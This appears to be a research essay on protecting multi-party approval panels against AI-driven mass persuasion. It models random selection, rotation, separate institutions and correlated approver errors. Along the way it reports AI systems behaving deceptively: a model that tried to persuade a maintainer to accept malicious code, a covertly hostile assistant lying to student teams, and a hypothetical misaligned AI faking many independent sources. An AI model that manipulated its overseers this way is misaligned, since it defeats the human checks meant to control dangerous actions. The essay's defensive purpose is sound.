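# Choosing approvers so that one persuader cannot sway them all: separate institutions, rotation and random selection

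## What approval panels are meant to do and how mass persuasion threatens them

Multi-party approval lets an action go ahead only when several people have consented to it. Banks use it for large payments, and software teams use it for changes to important code. The US Air Force uses it for nuclear missiles. Two officers must turn two keys at once, and the keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both. In each case, the rule is meant to stop a corrupt, careless or gullible person from doing great harm alone.

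Approvers are the people whose consent counts. The pool is everyone eligible to serve, the panel is the group of approvers who decide one request, and the threshold is the number of yes votes the request needs.

### Two signatures on a payment

The simplest example of the rule is a bank transfer, where one employee enters the payment and a second must check and release it before the money moves. Kayhan (2024), in *Why Dual Approval Matters*, an article for Citigroup's customers, calls them the maker and the checker. NCUA's *Wire Transfer Internal Controls* (2017), guidance from the US regulator of credit unions, adds a reconciler, who compares the records afterwards. A credit union with too few staff to split the work may ask a board member to approve transfers instead. Examiners of US banks look for the same separation, and their checklist, FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2025), covers who can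 initiate a transfer and who can approve it.

Requiring more than one approver assumes that two authorised people are much less likely to collude than one is to misbehave alone. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a guideline for the state's computer systems, states this assumption openly. It is reasonable for ordinary fraud. A clerk might steal because of a gambling debt or a grudge, and the manager who must also sign probably has neither. To get the second signature, the clerk has to find another dishonest person, and anyone the clerk confides in may tell the auditors. Honest mistakes also tend to differ from person to person, so a second reader catches some of what the first one missed.

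The assumption fails when both signers go wrong for the same reason. Suppose a fraudster sends a forged invoice, and the clerk and the manager both check only the invoice. Both sign in good faith, without colluding. The forgery is a common shock, an event or message that sways many approvers together, so that their errors are correlated. Calling the supplier on a number the bank already had would be a much better safeguard than a third signer, who would add very little by checking the same invoice.

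### Targeted and mass persuasion

Targeted persuasion aims to influence chosen individuals, and each additional person takes more money or effort. Bribery is the clearest example, since each additional official must be paid and might reveal the scheme. Mass persuasion reaches the whole pool of approvers with little extra effort per person. Newspapers and broadcasters have long practised it, but they give everyone the same message and don't answer each person's objections.

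AI systems remove that limit. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) contrasts older tools such as school curricula and public broadcasting, which are slow and costly to adapt, with AI tools that can write, test and personalise messages for millions of people at very low marginal cost. An attacker can now make a message as personal as the offer of a bribe, while reaching each additional person costs very little, as with a broadcast. Individual and mass persuasion therefore differ in how the cost grows with the number of people targeted, whether or not the attacker tailors the message.

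Kunievsky's model of how human elites shape public opinion assumes that the cost of moving opinion rises faster than the share of people moved, because a small group is much easier to change than a whole society. Convincing everybody can therefore be expensive even when reaching them is cheap. A pool of a few dozen approvers who read the same briefings and use the same AI assistant might be easier to move together than a country is, though that is a guess.

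A single AI system could also look like many independent sources. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, an essay from early 2026, imagines an AI system that wants to turn a politician against a longtime adviser. A remark by the chief of staff, a think-tank report and many emails from constituents all count against the adviser, and all trace back to the same AI. Approvers in that position would take the agreement among their sources for confirmation. In the discussion under the essay, its author suggests that untrustworthy human advisers have done limited damage partly because each could rarely influence many decision makers. One commenter was not convinced and expected AI advisers to have about as much influence as human technical advisers, at least while decision makers still understand enough to judge the advice.

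The current extent of the threat is disputed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments in which AI systems beat expert human persuaders in single conversations. But Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that a chatbot arguing covertly for two months barely changed people's views, while one openly persuasive conversation did change them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, both doubt that the laboratory results have carried over to the world so far. Even so, during testing a model tried to persuade one kind of approver, the human maintainer of an open-source project, to accept malicious code, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence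 people?* (2026).

### Before and after the panel is known

The timing of an attack also matters, because an attacker who acts before the panel is selected has to try to influence people in the pool without knowing who will serve. After the selection, the attacker can ignore everyone who wasn't chosen. An adaptive attacker is one who can choose whom to influence after learning who is on the panel.

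Trials offer examples of both mass and targeted persuasion. A newspaper campaign in the months before a trial influences the whole district from which the court will draw its jurors. A stranger who approaches a juror in the car park during the trial is targeting a member of a known panel. Waiting until the jury is chosen helps the stranger a great deal, because only a few people are then worth approaching, but it helps the newspaper much less because its readers include the future jurors anyway.

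Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, write that most known human insiders, people who betray an organisation's trust from within, turned after they had joined, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. If approvers follow the same pattern, vetting at recruitment will miss most of those who later turn, because they were still loyal when vetted. However, Martin and Mercer call the evidence on insider risk flimsy and point out that the best insiders may never be discovered, so the known cases could be a skewed sample. Joining an organisation also differs from joining a panel, since an employee who turned in her tenth year may still have done so well before anyone picked her to decide a particular request.

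### A pool of 60 and a panel of five

The example used from here on is an organisation with 60 people eligible to approve requests. Each request goes to a panel of five of them and passes with at least three yes votes. An attacker wants one harmful request to pass. A swayed approver is one who will vote for that request because of the attacker's influence. The example assumes that all other approvers will vote against it.

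A panel is compromised when it has enough swayed approvers to meet the approval threshold, which here is three of five. To get a harmful request approved, an attacker needs at least three swayed people on the same panel.

The example simplifies how real approvers behave. Some would approve the harmful request without any help from an attacker, because they were tired or because nobody had explained it to them. A half-convinced approver might change sides after listening to a colleague, and one who noticed the campaign might report it, which matters more than a single no vote. The example also includes no harmless requests, so it doesn't show what an organisation loses when a design delays or blocks something useful.

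### Five designs and the links they break

To succeed, the attacker has to find out who will decide, get a message to them, persuade enough of them, and keep them persuaded until they vote. Five designs interfere with different steps of this process.

Drawing approvers from separate institutions addresses the common cause. The organisation might fill some of the five seats from a regulator, a university or another company instead of taking all five approvers from one department, on the theory that people with different employers and briefings are less likely to fall for the same message. The credit union that borrows a board member to approve its transfers does a mild version of this. The approvers are less independent than they appear if their institutions all rely on the same AI assistant.

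Rival pairing requires consent from people with opposing interests, such as nominees of two competing parties. This makes it even harder for one argument to persuade every approver, because an argument that pleases one side should make the other suspicious. An attacker can get round this by telling each side a different story, which personalised messages make easy.

Under rotation, the organisation replaces approvers on a schedule or after a fixed term, so an approver whom someone has won over may have left the panel by the time the request arrives. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends in its catalogue of security controls that organisations using two-person approval consider rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion.

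Sortition means drawing the panel from the pool at random. If the draw comes late enough and the result stays secret, an attacker cannot know in advance whom to target. Citizens' assemblies use sortition to choose panels from a pool of volunteers. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) treats roughly equal chances of selection as a core principle of such draws, and notes that unequal chances create incentives to manipulate the process. An attacker with a limited budget would likewise start with the people most likely to be picked.

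Isolation cuts approvers off from outside influence, from shared sources or from one another until they have voted, as when a court keeps jurors in a hotel during a trial. It stops a persuader's message from reaching approvers and stops one swayed approver from passing it on to the rest, but it cannot undo what they already believed before they were isolated.

Mass persuasion before selection is a problem for all five methods. Rotation and random draw make it hard to find the people who will serve as approvers, but an attacker who can reach all 60 people in the pool doesn't need to find them. If most of the pool is swayed, a fair lottery will usually produce a panel that is mostly swayed too. Isolation starts too late to prevent this. Separate institutions and rival pairing are the most likely to help, but only to the extent that the approvers' beliefs have different origins.

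An emergency override, or break-glass procedure, lets someone act without the usual approvals, so a persuader may need to convince only one person that the emergency is real. NIST advises organisations to weigh the risk of two-person approval where public safety requires an immediate response, and its catalogue separately provides for an audited override in cases such as a threat to human life.

### What kinds of evidence exist

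Mathematical models can show what follows if an attacker sways a given number of people at a given cost. In laboratory experiments, researchers have given mock jurors slanted news before a trial, and have let players offer bribes to officials who either stay in post or rotate. Researchers can also use records from banks, customs services and courts to reconstruct what happened when approvers changed. Most of this evidence concerns bribery, fraud or publicity.

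That is a problem because a bribed official knows he is doing wrong and fears exposure, while a persuaded one may think she is doing her duty. So for each finding we need to ask why the design worked and whether that reason would still hold against a persuader. If compulsory leave exposes embezzlers because a stand-in discovers the doctored books, it will not expose a persuaded approver who has nothing to hide. If rotation hampers bribery because a briber and a new official need time to trust each other, it should also hamper an AI system that relies on months of friendly conversation, but not one that relies on a broadcast. The closest parallel to mass persuasion in the older research is pretrial publicity, which reaches many potential jurors at once and leaves them sincere, although readers can't get a reply to their objections from a newspaper.

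A direct test would have an AI persuader try to sway a pool of approvers, vary how the organisers pick the panel from that pool, and count how many harmful requests the panel approves. Searches of preprints and the web in December 2026 found no such experiment on any of the five designs or on a combination of them.

The closest study is *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), which put a secretly hostile AI assistant into 25 teams of three university students playing a trivia game. In each of 25 rounds, the students answered a question alone, saw the assistant's answer, discussed it, and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team's score was the number of points it had given to those who were right. For ten rounds the assistant did not try to mislead the students and was right 75% of the time. In each of the other 15, it decided whether to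 lie by using a model of how the students' trust would respond. When it lied, it supported the wrong answer given by the student with the best record so far. The researchers tried two such models, and both attacks harmed the teams.

So one AI system can mislead several people in a small group at the same time. The experiment does not show how to design a panel, because Musaffar and colleagues did not compare ways of choosing the group and nobody voted on whether an action should go ahead. The students also learned the correct answer after every round, and on average they gave fewer points to the assistant's choices as its failures accumulated. People approving a rare and dangerous action would seldom get such feedback.

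Other recent work is less directly relevant. *LLM Wardens* (2026) tests a second AI model that watches a user's conversation with a possibly hostile model, but this protects one person rather than a panel. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) describes all-AI teams with one saboteur in each. The teams lost little performance, perhaps because discussion diluted the saboteur's view just as it diluted the experts' views. That dilution depends on the other members being unaffected, and mass persuasion might affect them too.

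## Probability models of a compromised panel

Suppose an attacker has won over six of the 60 people in the pool before the organisation draws its panel of five. In a fair draw, every possible set of five is equally likely, so the risk of a compromised panel is the share of those sets that contain at least three of the six.

### A random draw from a pool with six swayed people

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people out of a. The organisation could draw C(60, 5) = 5,461,512 different panels. A panel with exactly three swayed members has three of the six swayed people and two of the other 54, so there are C(6, 3) × C(54, 2) = 20 × 1,431 = 28,620 such panels. Another 810 panels have four swayed members, and six panels have five. That makes 29,436 compromised panels, or 0.54% of the total.

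For a pool of N people with S of them swayed, and a panel of n, the general formula is

P(exactly k swayed members) = C(S, k) × C(N − S, n − k) / C(N, n)

The risk is the sum of the hypergeometric probabilities for every k from the threshold up to n. It grows much faster than the number of swayed people. It is 5% when 12 of the 60 are swayed and 15% when 18 are. Requiring four yes votes instead of three would cut the original 0.54% risk to about 0.015%.

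An attacker who sways three people without knowing who will serve compromises the panel in about one of every 3,400 draws. If the attacker knows the five members in advance, swaying three of them guarantees success. These probabilities don't account for the resources each attempt takes or how many attempts the attacker can make.

### When the message reaches everyone

Now suppose the attacker uses mass persuasion, with a message that sways each person in the pool with probability p. If people respond independently of one another, the number of swayed members on a panel of n follows the binomial distribution:

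P(exactly k swayed members) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

For a panel of five with a threshold of three, the risk is 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵. The table compares this with the risk for a panel of fifteen that also decides by majority.

| Chance of swaying each person (p) | Five members, three votes needed | Fifteen members, eight votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 0.003% |
| 0.3 | 16% | 5% |
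| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 79% |

At p = 0.1 the message sways six of the 60 on average, but the risk is 0.9% instead of 0.54% because the number swayed now varies. Sometimes the message sways ten or twelve people, and those cases raise the risk by more than the cases with two or three lower it.

The binomial formula doesn't take into account how the organisation chose the five approvers, so it gives the same risk for a panel drawn by lot an hour before the vote as for five permanent, publicly known approvers. Drawing lots still prevents a dishonest manager from picking the five people who are most easily persuaded.

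Larger panels help when p is below one half and do harm when it is above. In a large panel the share of swayed members is usually close to p, so the result depends less on chance. If p is 0.6, the organisation is protected only when most members happen to resist, which is less likely on a panel of fifteen than on a panel of five.

This result is specific to majority voting. If the organisation requires 80% of the panel to vote yes, the risk at p = 0.6 is 34% for a panel of five and 9% for a panel of fifteen, so the larger panel is safer again. Whether a larger panel is safer depends on whether the threshold, as a share of the panel, is above or below p. With a higher threshold, it also takes fewer people to block a good request.

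### A message that works on many people or on nobody

Independence is the weakest assumption in these calculations, because a common shock can sway many approvers together.

Suppose the message works with probability 0.2. When it works, it sways each approver with probability 0.5, and when it fails, it sways nobody. Each approver's chance of being swayed is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, the same as before, so an organisation that only measured how persuadable its approvers were on average would notice no difference. But when the message works, a panel of five has a 50% chance of being compromised, so the overall risk is 0.2 × 50% = 10%, compared with 0.9% for independent approvers.

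A random draw does not reduce this risk. If the message has worked, about 30 of the 60 people are swayed, and a panel of five has a 50% chance of including at least three of them. If it has failed, any panel of five is safe. Drawing a fresh panel for every request would leave the risk at 10%. A panel of fifteen would not help either, since its majority also has a 50% chance of being compromised when the message works.

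### Five institutions and the sources they share

Now suppose that each of the five members comes from a different institution, and that the message works or fails independently in each one. Each member still has a 10% chance of being swayed, but the risk of a compromised panel drops back to 0.9%, because the attacker now needs the message to work in at least three institutions.

In another model, some institutions get their analysis from the same AI assistant, so the message works in all of them or none. The remaining institutions stay independent.

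| Institutions that share one source | Risk of a compromised panel |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| Two | 1.7% |
| Three | 4.0% |
| Four | 7.0% |
| All five | 10% |

The big jump in risk comes when three institutions share a source, because a single success can then give the attacker enough votes. If two pairs of institutions each share a source and the fifth has its own, the risk is only 2.2%. So for a panel like this one, a sensible rule would be that no single source should inform enough seats to meet the threshold. Applying the rule requires knowing where each institution gets its information, which may be hard to tell from its name.

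### Larger panels and a pool that has shifted

The 60-person example assumes that every unswayed approver votes correctly. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (Lago, Castellana and Nemše, 2026) drops that assumption. It studies panels, such as groups of AI models, that vote on whether to accept a proposed answer, and calculates how often a small panel reaches the same decision as the population it came from. All three authors work at GenLayer Labs, which develops a network that uses such panels.

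Two models describe how an attacker could contaminate the population before the draw. In the fixed-share model, some fraction of the population is hostile and always votes against the honest decision, while everyone else votes as they would have without the attack. In the targeted model, the attacker converts the same fraction but converts only people who would have voted correctly.

Suppose 75% of honest approvers would vote correctly and the attacker controls 30% of the population. Under the fixed-share model, three quarters of the remaining 70% vote correctly, so 52.5% of all votes are correct. Under the targeted model, correct votes fall from 75% to 45%. A very large panel would therefore almost always decide correctly under the fixed-share model and wrongly under the targeted one. If every honest approver votes correctly, as in the 60-person example, the two models give the same answer.

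In both models, a larger panel reduces the chance that the draw misrepresents the population, but it cannot correct a shift in the population itself. Lago and colleagues give a formula for the limit in the fixed-share model. With a fifth of the population hostile, honest approvers must vote correctly more than 62.5% of the time before large majority panels become reliable. Under targeted contamination, the requirement is 70%. Below those levels, adding members makes a wrong decision more likely, as it did at p = 0.6.

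In a pilot, AI models cast 40 votes on each of 50 hand-picked cases. For 47 of the cases, a panel of seven drawn from the 40 votes had at most a 1% chance of disagreeing with the full set. This was still true of 44 cases after four of the 40 votes were changed in the most damaging way. Modest contamination therefore does little harm when the pool starts out nearly unanimous.

That result treats the 40 votes as the entire pool. When Lago and colleagues treated them as a sample from a larger population, they could not certify any case for panels of seven. An organisation that has estimated p from a small survey also has only a sample, so it knows much less than one that has counted its swayed approvers.

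A panel can vote consistently and still be wrong. In the pilot, the researchers wrote 13 cases to have no determinate answer, but nine of these cases still passed a test of consistent voting for panels of 47. The models may have shared a convention or a bias.

### How many independent votes a panel contains

Lago and colleagues cite an estimate that nine AI judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. The estimate comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Kohli asked nine models from seven families to decide, for each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgment as an error when it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators.

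The estimate uses a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Nine judges count as nine if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and as one if they always err together (ρ = 1). Kohli measured ρ at 0.391, which gives nine judges 2.18 effective votes. As n grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent votes.

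The majority vote of the nine model judges was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

Choosing models from different companies did not help much. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 configurations of AI judges to validate product labels, reports a clearer benefit from mixing families, with a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Even so, the 21 configurations amounted to about 2.6 effective votes.

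People did better in Kohli's data, where ten annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. But these figures probably overstate how independent human panels are. Kohli drew the ten labels for each item from the pooled answers of all annotators, so the calculation detects items that are hard for everybody but misses blind spots shared by two particular people. Also, nobody was trying to mislead the annotators.

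The same formula applies to the common shock. The chance that the message sways both of two given approvers is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%, compared with 1% if they were independent. This gives a correlation of 0.44, which makes five approvers worth 1.8 independent votes.

### What jury theorems add

The Marquis de Condorcet proved the first jury theorem in 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters are independent, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that real jurors all see the same body of evidence, so their votes are not independent as the theorem requires. Secret voting doesn't solve this, because people who never influence each other can still respond to the same cause (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,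 2021).

The encyclopedia also presents a more realistic theorem, in which circumstances sometimes mislead the voters. As the group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the chance that circumstances favour the truth, plus half the chance that they are neutral. In the common-shock example, the message fails 80% of the time, and circumstances are then favourable. The other 20% of the time, circumstances are neutral because each approver is equally likely to vote either way. The limit is therefore 80% + 10% = 90%, and the remaining 10% is the risk that stayed the same when the panel grew from five to fifteen.

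In another common model, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise ignores the leader. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that if the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between two votes is the square of the probability of copying. A correlation of 0.44 therefore means that approvers copy the leader two thirds of the time.

Karge also restates a limit on how often voters can copy a leader before the theorem no longer guarantees that large groups approach certainty. For voters who would be right 90% of the time on their own, the limit is about 44% of the time, which is a correlation of only 0.20.

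Neither the correlation nor the effective number of votes determines the risk, however. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, discuss a result by the economist Serguei Kaniovski that groups with the same individual accuracy and the same correlation between pairs can have very different majority accuracy. The panel of five illustrates it. In each of these cases an approver has a 10% chance of voting for the harmful request, the correlation is 0.44 and the panel is worth 1.8 effective votes:

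- With the common shock described above, the risk is 10%.
- With an opinion leader who is wrong 10% of the time and whom approvers copy two thirds of the time, it is 8.4%.
- With a message that sways everybody 4.7% of the time, and approvers who otherwise go wrong independently 5.6% of the time, it is 4.9%.

An organisation could use the effective number as a warning that its approvers make the same mistakes. To calculate the risk, it would also need to know how those mistakes cluster.

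Approvers' votes can also become correlated because they talk to each other. In simulations by Braha and de Aguiar, votes were more strongly correlated and majorities were less accurate in networks where influence ran through a few well-connected people than in networks where people mostly listened to their neighbours.

### Backup pumps that fail together

Engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. A reactor might have three emergency pumps, each of which fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together one time in a million. But if 5% of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables all three, they will fail together about one time in 2,000, which is 500 times as often.

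This is the beta-factor model, and beta is the 5%. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook from the US nuclear regulator, describes it as a simplified approach for cases with little data. The regulator's own plant models use alpha factors, which give separate probabilities to events that disable one component, two components and so on. Atwood's *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model* (1980) analyses a model even closer to the one used here. In Atwood's model, random shocks hit a system, and each component then fails with the same probability. Components can also fail on their own between shocks.

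The handbook lists factors that can make components fail together, including a shared environment, maintenance, and design or manufacturer. It warns that components from different manufacturers may still share a design. The Sequoyah nuclear plant had both motor-driven and turbine-driven feedwater pumps, presumably in part so that one fault would not stop both kinds. In 1998 the packing, a weak part they had in common, failed in both.

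### Inputs that nobody has measured

Reliability engineers can base their models on data because nuclear plants report equipment failures. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates*, which cover common-cause failures, draw on 15 years of these reports. No comparable record exists for people who approve dangerous actions. Nobody has measured how likely a persuasion campaign is to sway a typical approver, how often a campaign works on a whole group at once, or what share of the group it sways when it does. The correlation between approvers at different institutions is also unknown, as is how often unswayed approvers would approve a harmful request by mistake.

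The probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 in the common-shock example are therefore illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If a message instead works half the time and then has a one-in-five chance of swaying each approver, each approver's overall chance of being swayed is still 10%, but the panel's risk is 2.9% instead of 10%.

An organisation could measure some of this itself by slipping harmful test requests in among the real ones, recording who approves them, and calculating how closely the errors of different approvers match, much as Kohli did with AI judges. That would reveal shared carelessness. To measure shared persuadability, the organisation would have to run persuasion campaigns against its own approvers. It would need many trials, because a type of message that works only one time in five will fail in all of the first three trials about half the time.

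## Models of an attacker's budget and the timing of the draw

An attacker's chances depend on how many people the attacker has the resources to sway, and on whether the attacker knows which people will decide. Suppose that swaying a person always works and takes the same resources for everybody. The resources needed for an attack can then be measured by the number of people the attacker must sway.

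### The price of a known panel and of a secret one

In the 60-person example, an attacker is certain to compromise a permanent panel with publicly known members by persuading three of them. If the organisation instead draws the panel by lot and keeps the result secret until the vote, the attacker has to persuade people in the pool without knowing who is on the panel. Persuading 30 of the 60, ten times as many people, gives a 50% chance of compromising the panel.

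The first few persuasions barely raise the attacker's chance of success. Swaying 12 people gives a 5% chance, and reaching 95% takes 48. The attacker needs the fewest persuasions per success, about 50 on average, when swaying 43 people, which gives an 87% chance. The secret draw should therefore deter an attacker who values the harmful request at more than three persuasions but less than 50.

Approaching more people also raises the risk of exposure. If each person has a 2% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that someone reports it is 6% for three people and 45% for 30.

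If the threshold rises from three to four of five votes, an attacker must sway four people instead of three when the panel is known, and 42 instead of 30 for an even chance when it is secret. Enlarging the panel to fifteen, with eight votes needed, raises the number to eight for a known panel but leaves it at 30 for an even chance against a secret one.

These figures hold only if the panel's membership stays secret until it votes. If the organisation names the members a week ahead and the attacker can sway three people in a week, the number of people the attacker must sway falls back to three. It may be even lower if the attacker has already swayed some of the pool. With 12 of the 60 swayed, the panel will include one of them on average, so the attacker would need only two more.

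Against mass persuasion, enlarging the pool doesn't raise the price.

| Attack | Pool of 60 | Pool of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Swaying a majority of a known panel | 3 people | 3 people |
| An even chance against a secret panel | 30 people | 300 people |
| A message that sways half of those it reaches | 1 broadcast | 1 broadcast |

If a broadcast costs as much as persuading ten people individually, an attacker facing a known panel will still approach three members individually. Against a secret panel, the broadcast is cheaper than individual approaches, so the secret draw may simply push the attacker towards mass persuasion.

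### Terms shorter than the time it takes to persuade

Rotation works against attackers who need time. Suppose persuading an approver takes L weeks, a term lasts T weeks, and the attacker starts on the first day. The approver is then swayed for the last T − L weeks, a share 1 − L/T of the term. If L is six weeks, the share is 77% for 26-week terms, 25% for eight-week terms, and zero for terms of six weeks or less.

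This is a special case of the model in *Mitigating Covert Compromises* (Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags, 2013), which covers how often an organisation should change its passwords or reinstall its servers if it cannot tell whether an intruder is inside. In the model, an attack takes time and fails if the defender resets the system before it finishes. If resets follow a fixed schedule, the attacker's best strategy is either to attack immediately after each one or never to attack. The attacker gives up when an attack costs more than the expected time in control is worth, so rotation can deter attacks even when T is longer than L. For example, if swaying an approver costs the value of ten weeks' control of the seat, an attack is not worthwhile when terms are shorter than 16 weeks.

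The share of time understates the danger if the attacker can choose when to submit the request. If five members all begin eight-week terms on the same day, the attacker can sway three of them by the end of week six and submit the request in week seven.

Staggering the terms changes this. The table shows the share of time the panel is compromised when persuasion takes six weeks and the attacker tries to persuade all five members at once.

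| Length of term | All five replaced on the same day | One replaced at a time, at even intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 25% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 50% | 50% |
| 26 weeks | 77% | 100% |

With staggered eight-week terms, only one or two members have served for at least six weeks at any moment, so the attacker can never get three votes by waiting. This remains true for terms of up to ten weeks. With 26-week terms, at least three members have served that long at any moment, so staggering helps the attacker.

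*FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues) studies the case in which an attacker must control all of several resources, as with a panel that must be unanimous. Suppose there are three resources, the attacker strikes all of them together at random times, and the defender resets each one as often, on average, as the attacker strikes. The attacker then holds all three 25% of the time if the defender resets them independently, and 50% of the time if the defender always resets them together.

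Their model extends the game in *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012), in which an attacker takes over a resource without the defender noticing. In that game, resetting on a fixed schedule is a very poor defence against an attacker who can see when the last reset happened, because they can strike just after each one. If resets are random, knowing when the last one happened doesn't help the attacker predict the next. But random terms have a drawback for approvers, because some will be long. If terms average eight weeks but have the same chance of ending on any given day, a seat is swayed 47% of the time, compared with 25% for fixed eight-week terms.

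These results depend on L. If one hour of conversation is enough, an approver is swayed more than 99.9% of the time with an eight-week term and 99.4% of the time with a one-week term. Kalla found that a single openly persuasive conversation changed people's views, which suggests that L could sometimes be this short. In that case, rotation would work only if the organisation replaced the approvers for every request and kept their names secret until they voted.

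For people swayed before they take office, L is effectively zero, so rotation gives no protection. Rotation can even help an attacker work through the pool. Five seats with eight-week terms need about 32 people a year. If the attacker sways each of them in office and they stay swayed, more than half of a pool of 60 will be swayed after a year, even though the attacker never worked on more than five people at once.

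Models of attackers that move between computers avoid this problem by assuming that defenders can clean an infected machine. Ostrovsky and Yung (1991), in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, allow every machine to become infected at some point, but only a fraction at any one time, because detection keeps pace with infection. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, in *Proactive secret sharing*, apply a similar idea to a secret split among several holders, who periodically renew their shares without changing the secret so that an attacker cannot collect old shares one by one over the years. An organisation has no comparable way to undo persuasion, so a persuaded approver returns to the pool with the same beliefs.

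### Two hundred chances at a favourable panel

Drawing a fresh panel for every request avoids the problem of long terms, but it also gives the attacker another chance each time. With six of the 60 people swayed, the risk is 0.54% per draw. If the attacker submits 200 harmful requests and each goes to a new panel, the chance that at least one panel is compromised is

1 − (1 − 0.0054)^200 ≈ 66%

The attacker passes an even chance at the 129th request. With 12 people swayed, it takes only 14.

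A panel drawn once and kept for all 200 requests would have a 0.54% chance of being compromised, provided that the attacker did not target its members after the draw. The average number of compromised decisions is about 1.1 in both cases, because the permanent panel is rarely compromised but, when it is, all 200 decisions are affected. But for an action that nobody can undo, one bad decision is enough, so the 66% chance of at least one compromised decision matters more than the average.

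In practice, 128 refusals of a dangerous request ought to alert the organisation. An attacker who can see the panel before submitting avoids these refusals by waiting for a favourable panel. The organisation should therefore fix the exact text of a request before it draws the panel.

Another option is to limit resubmission. An attacker allowed two attempts has a 1.1% chance of getting a compromised panel, and one allowed five has a 2.7% chance. The limit works only if somebody can recognise a reworded request, and it also blocks people who have honestly corrected a bad proposal. Sending the revised request back to the original panel avoids a new draw, but by then the attacker may know who the members are and would again need to compromise only three people.

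Stricter approval rules also help. Over 200 attempts, requiring four votes out of five cuts the risk from 66% to 3%, and requiring two separately drawn panels to agree instead cuts it to 0.6%. A second panel helps much less against a common shock. In the earlier example, where a message works 20% of the time and then sways half the pool, a second panel only halves the 10% risk. If one panel's approval is enough and the attacker can keep resubmitting, the risk climbs towards 20%, because almost every message that works will eventually reach a compromised panel.

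### Lotteries whose results only the winners know

Researchers in distributed computing, in which many computers have to agree without a central authority, have studied adaptive attackers for decades. In *Algorand*, Chen and Micali (2016) designed a public ledger of payments to withstand an attacker who can instantly take over any user's computer, so long as honest users make up two thirds of all users or hold two thirds of the money in the system. Small committees of randomly chosen users approve each new block of payments. If the system announced the members' names, the attacker could take over the whole committee before it acted.

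Each computer therefore runs the lottery privately. It combines a public random number, called the seed, with its own secret key to find out whether it has won a place. Nobody else can calculate the result without the key, but the winner can prove it to everyone. The winner publishes the proof together with its vote, and an attacker who takes over the computer then cannot call the message back. The vote takes several steps, and a new committee handles each one, so a member has no further role once it has revealed itself.

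The seed needs protection too. If it came directly from the previous block, an attacker could try slightly different payments in that block until the next draw favored them. Chen and Micali warn that someone controlling a thousandth of the players could then control every leader (the user chosen to propose a block). An ordinary lottery has the same weakness if the person running it can secretly discard a result. With six swayed people in the pool of 60, about one panel in 186 is compromised, and a computer that kept redrawing would find one almost at once.

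Unequal chances of selection also help an attacker. *Formal Modeling and Verification of the Algorand Consensus Protocol in CADP* (2025) explains that a member's influence in Algorand depends on its stake, the money it holds in the system. Satija, Mehra and colleagues point out in *Blockene* (2020) that attackers have unlimited time to target the users with the largest stakes, because those users serve most often. Their own system, which runs on smartphones, gives every user an equal vote.

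To save battery power, however, Blockene exposes the members of a committee a few minutes before they act. Satija and colleagues think bribery in that interval is unlikely because a phone's network address doesn't give an attacker an easy way to message its owner, and the app ignores unexpected traffic. They also assume that honest members won't seek a bribe. An organisation's approvers have less protection, because anyone with a staff directory can write to them. Even Blockene hides the users who propose blocks until the last minute.

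*YOSO* (short for "you only speak once"), by Gentry, Halevi and colleagues, extends single-use committees to general computation. Each participant stays hidden, sends one message and then has no further role. According to *Constant-Round YOSO MPC Without Setup*, an attacker gains nothing by targeting a machine after it has sent its message. Such protocols still need an honest majority in every committee, and *SCALES* calls them "prohibitively expensive" in practice.

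Gentry and colleagues also describe a weakness in filling the committees by having a randomly chosen participant secretly appoint another. The attacker gains the seat by controlling either person, which roughly doubles the share of seats the attacker can expect to control. If an organisation chose its approvers this way, and 10% of the people in each role were swayed, a seat would be lost 19% of the time. The risk of a swayed majority on a panel of five would rise from 0.9% to 5%.

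Private lotteries still expose members when they vote. Perion, Tucci-Piergiovanni and Bazzi (2024), in *Secret Quorums*, consider an attacker fast enough to see the first votes and silence those members before their votes have spread. Their solution is to prove that an eligible member approved the payment without ever revealing which one. An organisation that copied this could never ask its approvers to explain a decision, because it would not know who they were.

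### What human panels can copy

Organisations can easily copy some of these methods. They can draw the panel late, keep the names secret until the votes are in, collect all the votes at once and use each panel for a single request. A physical lottery in front of witnesses can replace the seed.

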